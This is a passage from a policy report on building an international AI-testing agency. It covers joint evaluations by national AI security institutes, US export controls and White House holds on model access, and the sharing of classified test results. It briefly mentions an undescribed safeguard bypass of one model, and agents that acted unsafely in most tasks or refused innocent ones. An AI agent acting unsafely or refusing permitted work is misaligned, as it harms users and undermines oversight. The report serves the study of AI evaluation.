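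The agents behaved safely in only about 40% of tasks in English, and the best rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the best comparable figure in the earlier chatbot exercise was about 99%. The drop probably overstates the danger, because the institutes also recorded a failure when an agent refused an innocent task or, in the tasks on carelessness, couldn't use the tools. A clumsy agent could therefore score as poorly as a dangerous one. To address this, the institutes recommended that graders record more than a pass or a fail.

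The exercise also measured how well a language model can replace human graders. The two grading models disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and in most languages they graded more leniently than people did. Errors of this size could hide the small differences between languages that the exercise was designed to detect. An agency that wanted to test safeguards around the world would therefore still need fluent human graders. The smaller institutes have such graders, whom the institutes in London and Washington could not immediately get by spending more money.

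AISI led the other part, on cyberattacks. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia's institute ran two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They all started with the same settings of ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed something different, such as the token limit, the instructions or the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is).

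In the tests, one model became less accurate as the temperature setting rose, while the other barely changed, so using the same setting for both may put one at a disadvantage. The models also ran into faults in the testers' virtual machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but an agency that saw only the scores would not know that the testers were partly responsible for some of the failures.

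The institutes also found that doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, but warned that this might not hold for more capable models. In 2026, Mythos Preview was indeed still making progress on The Last Ones near 100 million tokens. Practising on older models is useful, but an agency that turned the results into fixed rules would soon underestimate new models.

#### How far the institutes' results differed

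An agency planning to compare laboratories would want to know how much two competent institutes' results differ when they run the same test. The exercises were not really designed to measure this. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run per language. This shows that Singapore could roughly repeat its own results. Japan then ran the Japanese test and Australia the Mandarin test, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. These runs came closest to checking one institute's results against another's, but each covered only one language, which is too little for a general estimate.

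The cyber tests do not settle the matter either. Each institute changed different settings after the common baseline, so a gap between the EU's scores and Australia's could come from the settings as easily as from the testers. UK AISI's summary also gives no scores for individual institutes.

Differences in results between languages may also partly reflect differences between graders. Each institute graded its own languages, and most languages had few graders. Vij and colleagues report that some graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. If French answers scored higher than Korean ones, the model might have been safer in French, or the French graders might have been more forgiving. In the agent exercise, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English answers, which is a good way to separate the two explanations. An agency could extend this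 check with little extra work by having every institute grade the same hundred English answers before starting on its own language.

### What the other eight could offer

The exercises are a better guide to the smaller institutes' abilities than their names or official descriptions. The table shows what each member contributed to the second and third exercises and separates running tests from other work.

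| Member | Tests it ran | Other work in the two exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Mandarin tests; cyber tests | Translated prompts, graded answers, read cyber transcripts |
| Canada | None reported | Translated prompts, graded answers, read cyber transcripts |
| European Union | Cyber tests | Read cyber transcripts |
| France | Variations of the fraud and data-leak tests | Supplied tasks, translated prompts, graded answers |
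| Japan | Japanese tests | Translated prompts, graded answers, checked Singapore's English grading |
| Kenya | None reported | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated prompts, graded answers, read cyber transcripts |
| Singapore | Main multilingual tests; main fraud and data-leak tests | Led both, wrote the grading guides, analysed the results |
| South Korea | Variations of the fraud and data-leak tests | Translated prompts, graded answers, read cyber transcripts |
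| United Kingdom | Cyber tests | Led the cyber work |
| United States | Did not take part | Did not take part |

Seven of the ten members ran tests, which is encouraging for an agency that hopes to qualify several laboratories. Singapore looks like the strongest candidate after AISI and CAISI, since it managed large tests from start to finish and got eight other institutes to follow a common procedure. Australia and the EU's AI Office have run the kind of cyber test that the agency would probably want most, but running a public set of hacking tasks is much easier than building something like The Last Ones.

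Canada and Kenya contributed to these two exercises without running models, and such work would still be valuable to an agency. Kenya's institute wrote fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and provided fluent Kiswahili speakers. An agency that counted only engineers and computers would overlook these contributions, then have to pay for the same skills later, when a model that behaved well in English turned out to behave badly in Kiswahili.

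Some of the capacity on such a list belongs to other organisations. For the multilingual exercise, Australia drew on five outside groups, including the national science agency's data unit, a university institute and a private security laboratory. This is a sensible way for a small institute to work on a downloadable model. With an unreleased model, the developer would have to agree to each group's involvement, and might accept the institute but refuse its partners. Australia could then have much less capacity for the agency's most sensitive tests than its record suggests.

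The founders should therefore ask each of the eight institutes for details that the exercises do not show: its annual budget, when its funding ends, how many of its own employees can design and run a test, what hardware it controls, and which developers have agreed to give it models before release. They should also ask how many weeks of work it would promise the agency each year. An institute with 15 engineers that firmly commits to ten weeks might be more useful than one with 100 that helps when it can.

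Many of the existing ties are with UK AISI, which has agreed partnerships with the American, Canadian and Australian institutes and with Inria, a French research institute. The Australian agreement, which AISI announced in May 2026, covers best practice in evaluation and the sharing of research findings. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work after its evaluation of Mythos (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

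These agreements help other institutes learn AISI's methods, but they also make the pool of institutes less diverse than it looks. If five laboratories use AISI's software and learned to test from its staff, they may miss the same problems it does. Five matching results would then be less reassuring than an agency might suppose.

### Agreeing on how to test

The Network has made more visible progress on written guidance. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 to work out what they agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight areas of agreement. Most are sound scientific practice. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for faults and state how uncertain their results are. They should also report each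 evaluation separately, write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them, consider different languages and cultures, and decide whether they are measuring the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use.

An agency could adopt all eight points at once, since they contain little that a competent tester would dispute. The five questions that the members left open would cause it more trouble:

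- Should every test start from an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when time and money are short?
- Which details should they share, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should a standard report template be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, and not just the model inside it?

By July, individual institutes had published papers on three of these, as the AI Security Institute reported after the Seoul meeting. Singapore's institute addressed the testing of whole systems. France's recommended that evaluators first identify the decision their results will inform, then run light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, while allowing evaluators to withhold dangerous details such as biological or cyber test data. Each paper gives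 one institute's views and doesn't bind the other nine members, but the papers show that smaller institutes can do useful work on method without large budgets.

The Network's best-practice guidance, finished the same month, covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, keeping evaluations comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, and logging properly. An agency would need comparability most. But the guidance is for third-party evaluators, and there is no sign that the institutes have to follow it themselves. An agency could require them to follow it to qualify as laboratories, and could specify exact settings for each test.

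The US has had a good deal of influence on these documents, although it was absent from the second and third exercises. The guidance builds most notably on a NIST publication. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI as the Network's founder and says the February consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. It also presents American participation as a way to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", a phrase that is not in AISI's account of the same meeting. The members evidently agreed on how to run a good test but wanted the Network for different purposes. That agreement is enough for a forum, but it may not be enough once a test result has consequences for an American company.

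### What the joint work has yet to try

Conditions in the Network's exercises were much easier than those an agency would face. In the multilingual exercise, any institute could download the models. Most of the tasks in the later exercise came from public collections, so nobody had to trust a foreign government with a secret test. The institutes were mainly studying their own methods, so they could treat the scores as a by-product, and no developer was waiting for the results before a launch.

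Vij and colleagues name the two models in the multilingual exercise but call them Model A and Model B in the results, so readers cannot tell which one did worse. That may well have made it easier for nine governments to cooperate. An agency set up to warn the public about dangerous models could hardly do the same. Its members would have to agree to name the developer when publishing a bad result, even if the company came from one of their own countries.

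The nine institutes have also not yet tested how quickly they can work together against a deadline. AISI and CAISI needed at most a week for their preliminary work on Kimi K3, using tests they already had. The wider exercises involved translation, grading guides and long discussions about what counted as a safe answer. The nine could reuse much of that preparation for the next model, so they might be much faster a second time.

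A timed drill would be a cheap way to find out what each institute can contribute. When a strong new open-weight model appears, the agency could send the same instructions to Britain's AISI, the Singaporean and Australian institutes, and the EU's AI Office, specifying the tasks, token limit, number of attempts and tools. Each would have a week to run the tests without seeing the others' scores, and would send its complete logs to the agency. The drill would show which institutes could deliver on time and how much their results ordinarily differ, which has not yet been measured. Britain would have to let the other institutes use its test, The Last Ones, or the agency would need a new one of similar difficulty.

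The founders could hold such a drill before they had a treaty, a headquarters or an agreement with any developer. If only AISI delivered usable results, they would know that a pool of qualified laboratories was still some years away. If all four institutes did, the agency would have a choice of testers for open models, though access to closed models would still have to be solved separately.

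## Getting models across borders

A developer's home government can keep a closed model from foreign testers by ordering the developer not to export it, informally asking the developer to hold it back, or deciding which organisations get early access. Between June and September 2026 the US government issued such an order, made such requests, and reportedly took control of early-access lists. An international agency could be blocked in the same ways, whether it tested models itself or borrowed AISI's testers.

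### The June directive

On 12 June, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's statement, quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026). The dispute began when an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic considered the flaw minor and said other models shared it.

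A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had already tested both models before their launch (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), so the directive threatened AISI's follow-up work more than its initial testing. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An international agency that finished its own negotiations that month would have lost its offer too.

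On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of American "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day. Anthropic still had to work out foreign partners' access to Mythos 5 with the government.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes another line from the letter of 26 June, in which Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The published extracts give no details, but the commitment may well have given officials a say in Anthropic's later launches without another formal order.

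### Requests and partner lists

In late June two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed and released the model to a short list of partners on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. But Anthropic's two best models had been offline for two weeks, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

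President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June asking developers to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before release. Officials had reportedly cut this from 90 days after lobbying. The University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* points out that Trump also promised in the order that the process would not become a "licensing regime". But at the end of June, OpenAI's executives said that no voluntary framework existed yet.

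In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government's explicit approval for the lists of partners that receive their strongest cyber models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* also cites a White House official's denial that the government approves releases at all. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a company can formally choose its own partners and still wait until officials are satisfied with the list.

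The Trump administration met technology leaders on 4 August to finalise a security review of AI models before their release. The review was to cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). By September, officials had declined to publish the review's framework, and groups on the left and right were asking for it, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported. A foreign tester therefore couldn't look up its status under the framework.

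A partner list can exclude a tester by omitting its name, without anyone having to refuse it. It is also unclear whether a government institute counts as a partner. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI was able to test Mythos 5 even though the US had restricted the model to selected American organisations. Until September, then, AISI seems to have had access that did not depend on the lists.

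### The September hold

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI before launch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received the model, and that it was the first major model kept from AISI before launch. Anthropic gave no reason. The same month, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it didn't get Mythos 5.1 either.

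AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, played down the loss in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He passed on Anthropic's statement that nobody outside the US had the model, and pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). At that stage, it was reasonable to explain the loss as one company's decision about one model.

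It became less likely on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had approached OpenAI in June. A senior US official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

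This is a serious reason, because if a model can find unknown weaknesses in software, every government will want to fix its own systems before others have the same tool. But it is harder to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had finished with that model early enough to leave AISI some time. The policy may also have been newer or less strict than the official suggested.

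Delay also harms safety, because it keeps AISI, the larger of the two main testing teams, from testing a model before launch. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the treatment of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects more such delays because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He thinks a British-led network that depends on early access can look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. An agency with enforcement powers would look even more like one.

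Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between two newspaper reports, Politico's on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. We can't tell from these dates when the hold began or ended. If Mythos 5.1 fell under the same request, which Anthropic has not confirmed, AISI was cut off from Anthropic's newest model for at least 40 days. The hold may have been shorter for OpenAI. It evidently didn't stop the test of GPT-6 Astra, though it may have covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out on 22 September.

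The end of the wait is just as uncertain. On 12 October Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was confident that "we will be able to test the latest generation of models", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. This was a promise of access, so AISI may have waited longer for an actual model.

The Telegraph credited the reversal to Narayan's lobbying, while he credited a summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles. An agency would struggle to arrange the equivalent. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) also reports that the reversal concerned early access for the British government, so an agency could not assume that the reversal covered it too.

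Even a hold that works as the official described could leave an international agency with no test results before launch. If American agencies use all 30 days in the executive order, a foreign tester first sees the model on the day of release. An international agency that relied on AISI might then also have to wait for AISI to finish testing.

### When access counts as an export

The June directive was the only one of these measures with legal force. It rested on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether a tester needs a licence depends on whether the regulations cover the model, whether giving access to it is an export, and whether any rule requires a licence for that export.

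The rules cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. A model's weights probably qualify. Lutnick's letter went further and named the models themselves. If the models are the controlled items, Commerce had never imposed such a control before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick also did not identify the item the models were supposedly needed to make or use.

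US export rules treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rules therefore treat a British tester who receives a model's weights in San Francisco much like one who receives them in London.

It is less clear whether remote access counts as an export. A tester who uses a model through the developer's service never sees the weights or the code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology was not, by itself, a release.

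*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, suggests that Commerce might answer by pointing to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers, so that access gradually gives away the technology. The essay counters that people can laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner that version as a deemed export. The comparison is good, though a court might think that copying a frontier model matters more.

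Even a transfer that is clearly an export needs a licence only if some rule requires one. A January 2025 rule would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Lutnick created a new requirement with an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has often used such letters for sales of chip technology to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

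Lutnick cited two powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He used this country-specific power broadly, restricting even British testers and Anthropic's foreign engineers. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

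| What a foreign tester receives | Position before June 2026 | Under the June letter, for the two named models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a model on American servers, used from abroad | Generally not an export | Licence needed |
| The same answers, used inside the United States | Probably not a deemed export | Licence needed |
| Weights of a closed model | Probably an export, but Commerce was not enforcing its licence rule for weights | Licence needed |
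| Weights that anyone can download | Generally outside the controls | Not affected |

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the theory behind them. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS lacks this authority now, but passing it would remove the doubt. In any case, an agency should not count on the courts, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and a lawsuit could easily outlast the few weeks in which a pre-release test is useful.

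While the June letter was in force, Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export and faced criminal and civil penalties for exporting without one, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A tester would therefore have needed Anthropic to apply on its behalf. American export rules have standing exceptions that exempt some exports from individual licensing, but the letter's wording suggests that Commerce wanted to decide each case itself.

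The 26 June exemption is the best guide to what Commerce would want from an agency. The department assessed the risk of "diversion", meaning that the model might end up with someone else, decided that the safeguards were adequate, and listed the approved organisations by name. An agency would have more trouble than AISI passing such an assessment. It would probably have staff from many countries, and if China or Russia joined, officials could cite the risk described in the military-intelligence rule. The agency would need to show who could use the model, where it ran, and how it prevented other staff and member governments from gaining access.

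### What the developers' agreements allow

Even if AISI gets the model, whether it can share anything with the agency depends on its agreement with the developer, and little about these agreements is public. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI have been renegotiated and now "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Public descriptions of CAISI's agreements cover the kinds of testing they allow, including work in classified settings, but not whether CAISI may share a model, log or finding with another government.

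Britain is no more open about AISI's agreements. When a member of Parliament asked in January which developers had provided their latest models before release, Narayan answered that the government does not give a running commentary on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Unless a newspaper finds out, then, outsiders may not learn that AISI did not get a model before its release.

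The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of its results with the developer's name attached, and it says its work includes informing allied governments about emerging capabilities and risks. Developers evidently accept that AISI will share some conclusions with other countries. It is unclear from this whether AISI could send the agency a full set of logs, or let the agency's staff put their own questions to the model.

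Export law could restrict sharing even if the developer agreed. Lutnick's letter covered re-export (passing an item from one foreign country to another) as well as transfers within a country. Under a similar order, a licence for AISI probably would not have allowed an agency in Geneva to use the model too.

Export rules might also apply to some test logs. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whom the Harvard essay cites, has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if someone needs them to develop an item that the rules already cover. Commerce did not use this argument in June. If it adopted the argument, AISI could probably still send the agency a score of six out of ten, but a log containing a working attack might need a licence.

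Before relying on an institute, the agency should ask to see the clauses on onward sharing in the institute's agreements with developers, in confidence if necessary. It should ask separately about scores, written reports, complete logs and use of the model, because a developer may readily allow the institute to share scores but refuse to let the agency use the model. If an agreement requires consent for each disclosure, the institute should try to have the agency named as a recipient in advance. Otherwise the agency would have to ask permission just as the developer was preparing a launch and had most to lose from a bad result.

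### Three routes for an agency

The agency could avoid these borrowed terms by signing its own agreement with each developer. The agreement could specify how many days before release the agency gets the model, which safeguards the developer switches off, and what the agency may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both spoken in favour of international oversight, so they would find it awkward to refuse to negotiate. Companies that have not done so might decline.

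Even with a signed agreement, a developer could still hold a model back, as happened to AISI with Mythos 5.1. ENISA's months of talks suggest that a newcomer could also wait a long time and then receive a model that is no longer the newest. If the White House asked for a delay, a developer would have far more to fear from its own government than from the agency.

Member states could give the agency more leverage by requiring developers to have a model tested before selling it in their countries. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a UK regulator with powers to compel access to models and set conditions for release. If 30 countries imposed the testing requirement together, few developers could ignore it. The requirement would work best on a company that was merely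 reluctant to submit its model. It would give no leverage over a model like Mythos 5.1, which was not offered outside the US anyway, and a developer could not comply if American law forbade exporting the model.

A standing export licence would deal with the legal obstacle. Commerce would approve the agency before any dispute arose, and the licence would cover the agency's staff of every nationality, current and future models, and the laboratories that test on the agency's behalf. The exemption of 26 June covered Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, and a licence that named particular models would likewise be out of date at the next launch.

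Commerce could presumably revoke a standing licence about as quickly as it imposed the June controls. The developer could also still refuse to share a model, because a licence only permits an export. A bigger problem is that a licence would have made no difference in September, because the White House had only made a request. AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1, even though no public export order covered it and nobody had needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a foreigner after 30 June. The agency would also need a written promise from the White House that limits how long American agencies could keep a model to themselves.

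The agency could keep the model in the United States by renting secure rooms near the developers and sending its staff there to test it. The idea of a foreign tester working in the country is not new, since AISI announced a San Francisco office in 2024. Testing there would especially suit work on the weights, because developers most fear losing those and export law covers them most clearly.

It would not get round the June directive, though, which applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. The agency could send only its American staff. But the regulations also treat an organisation incorporated outside the US as a foreign person, so Commerce might argue that giving access to the agency's American staff meant giving access to the agency. Other member states might also doubt a result that only Americans had been allowed to check. And the US could keep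 testers out without using export law, by refusing them visas.

The agency would probably do best to combine these routes. It would sign its own agreements with developers and ask the US government for one written undertaking covering licences, partner lists and informal requests. It would use American premises for work on model weights. The undertaking would be the hardest part to get, and a later president could break it. But a public promise would make it more embarrassing for the government to quietly hold up a model, and the administration has shown that it will change course when an ally presses hard enough.

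The agency could also publish a list of the models it has requested, with the date of each request and whether it received the model before release, without needing anyone's consent. AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 became public through the press. With such a list, member states would know on launch day if the agency hadn't tested a model, and could warn their hospitals, banks and ministries to be careful with it.

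## Getting findings out of secret work

Suppose CAISI tests whether an unreleased model can help someone make a nerve agent. Even if the test goes perfectly, the international agency may learn nothing because the US government has classified the result. Classification is most likely when the test is about cyberattacks or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and those are the results member states would most want.

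### Why the most serious tests become secret

The questions, the expert answers and the results can each be secret. If a tester asks a model about one step in making a weapon, the question suggests that the government considers that step difficult. A few hundred such questions would show where a weapons programme tends to get stuck. The expert answers, which testers need to mark the model's answers, are more dangerous to release because they amount to instructions. From the results, an attacker can learn which model to use or, if the test involved real software, which weakness to exploit before anyone repairs it.

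Secrecy rules are strictest for nuclear weapons. In October 2024 President Biden told the Energy Department to develop rapid tests of whether models add to nuclear and radiological risks. His *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* provided for classified tests that used "restricted data", the legal category for information about making nuclear weapons. Under American law, such information is secret even if no official has classified it.

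The memorandum also called for a plan for classified biological tests. According to the Center for Health Security (2024), the plan had to include safeguards to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for "offensive capability development". Officials evidently worried that a government checking whether AI can help design a pathogen might appear to want one. That concern gives a host state some reason to let an international agency see part of the work.

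Governments differ on how much of their cyber testing to keep secret. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes cyber results for named models, both closed and open-weight. In June 2026 the US government decided to classify its own measurements of advanced cyber capabilities.

### Who does the secret testing in the US

CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, so for classified knowledge it turns to other departments, mainly through a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). CAISI's predecessor set up TRAINS in November 2024 with experts from the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members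 develop tests together, assess risks and try to make models misbehave.

According to Lawfare, the 2024 memorandum had the NSA handle cyber threats, the Energy Department handle nuclear and radiological threats, and Homeland Security handle chemical and biological threats. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with developers, which allow classified testing, fit this pattern. Evaluators from across the government can take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

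A finding may therefore belong to several departments. If an Energy Department laboratory wrote the questions, CAISI probably couldn't release the answers by itself. Outsiders may not know which tests a model took, since TRAINS had not disclosed its planned benchmarks when *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* was published.

In June 2026 the security agencies gained more control. President Trump's order of 2 June told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only has to be consulted. Three days later Trump signed a memorandum that rescinded Biden's, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline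 Procurement*. The new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is addressed to 15 officials, and the commerce secretary is not among them. TRAINS was set up to help carry out Biden's memorandum, so its position is now less certain.

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for sharing cyber assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It doesn't mention foreign governments or international bodies. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd took the order to mean that the NSA's director decides when sharing is appropriate (Budd, 2026). The wording is ambiguous, and the director may have power only over the threshold. The agency would want a written answer on who decides, because an intelligence service would probably share less than CAISI would.

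### Secrecy by law and secrecy by choice

A CAISI scientist who gave the agency a classified score could face prosecution, however harmless the score seemed. Someone with declassification authority would first have to declassify the score or approve the agency as a recipient. Other findings stay private only because an official prefers it, and that official can decide to release them at any time.

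The White House appears to have chosen to keep its framework for reviewing new models secret. The June order made the cyber benchmarking classified but did not require officials to keep the framework secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, on 4 August, the White House had no plans to publish it and only a select group of companies would know the details. The reason was unclear. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

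Officials could have good reason to hide the exact threshold for a covered model, since it might reveal what the NSA can measure. Their need to hide the timetable or the way they choose trusted partners is less clear. An agency that didn't know these rules would struggle to interpret an American statement that a model had been reviewed.

The halt to CAISI's reports also looks like a choice. CAISI leads unclassified tests, so classification law probably did not require officials to stop all its reports. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that in June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, instructed CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, syndicated in Hindustan Times). CAISI went on testing internally. The same sources said that White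 House officials had made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements.

The halt was also incomplete. On 17 July CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which it had finished nine days earlier, and on 23 July it published its joint assessment of Kimi K3. The order's 60-day deadline for the framework passed on 1 August, so a pause tied to carrying out the order might have ended then. But on 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

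Members of Congress from both parties objected. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary to justify the block on its reports. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna (2026)). In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to publish such findings "as appropriate", which leaves officials plenty of discretion.

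An institute that is ordered not to publish a report may still be able to share it in confidence. For unclassified tests, the agency could therefore ask for a written promise that it will receive the results within, say, 14 days, whether or not the public does. For classified tests, it should agree with the host state beforehand on what the unclassified version will contain, because officials will be tempted to negotiate over the wording once they know the score.

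### What an institute could hand over

An institute could give the agency its full records, a shortened report or just a verdict. It could also let the agency take part in the test, either by admitting the agency's staff or by using software that hides each side's secrets from the other.

| What the agency gets | What it could verify | What it would take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | The marking, the number of attempts recorded, any faults in the equipment | That the transcripts are complete and come from the right model |
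| Redacted report | Whether the method is sound and the figures agree with each other | That the transcripts support the figures, and that the deletions hide only what they must |
| Pass-or-fail statement | Who signed it | The test, the marking and the pass mark |
| Joint test by cleared staff | How the test ran and who marked it, through its own people | Their judgement, since colleagues cannot see the evidence |
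| Test that hides each side's secrets | That the agreed program ran and produced the score | The quality of the hidden questions, the security of the hardware and the identity of the model |

#### Transcripts and redacted reports

Raw transcripts would let the agency regrade the answers and find failures caused by the testers' machines. The transcripts for one model on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, can total a billion tokens, so the agency would need software to search them. In a weapons test, the transcripts would contain the instructions that the host state wants to hide, and export rules might also cover some of them. The agency should therefore expect full transcripts mainly for open models and simulated networks.

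A redacted report can still be quite informative. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) withholds the sensitive biological questions used in testing but reports that the model's safeguards blocked fewer of them than the American comparison models' safeguards did.

A report can also leave out something important without any visible deletion. In the Kimi K3 assessment, CAISI and AISI reported that the most capable American models had finished The Last Ones in six and seven of ten attempts, but did not name the models. An agency could not use this report to warn its members about a particular American model. The agency should ask the institute to mark every omission and give a reason, such as danger to the public, a developer's trade secret or the need to protect an intelligence source. Someone with clearance could then check a sample of the omissions.

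#### A bare verdict

A pass-or-fail statement hides close results. Suppose a model passes if it finishes The Last Ones in fewer than five of ten attempts. A model that would finish 60% of the time over many attempts still has about a one in six chance of passing by luck. The agency would have reason to ask for more attempts if it saw that the model had finished four times, but not if it saw only "pass".

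The American label "covered frontier model" would be a statement of this kind if officials shared it. The agency would learn that a model had crossed a threshold, but not what the threshold was or how the NSA had measured the model. This could still help a bank or hospital that only needed to know whether to take precautions. A "fail" from a developer's own government would be fairly convincing, since that government has little reason to invent one. The agency should give a "pass" much less weight.

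#### Sending cleared staff

In a joint test, the agency would send a few employees with security clearance from the host state. They could choose some of the questions, watch the test and mark the answers alongside the host's experts, but they couldn't tell their colleagues afterwards what they had seen. Thirty member states would have to rely on the word of two or three people, who would probably be citizens of the host state or a close ally.

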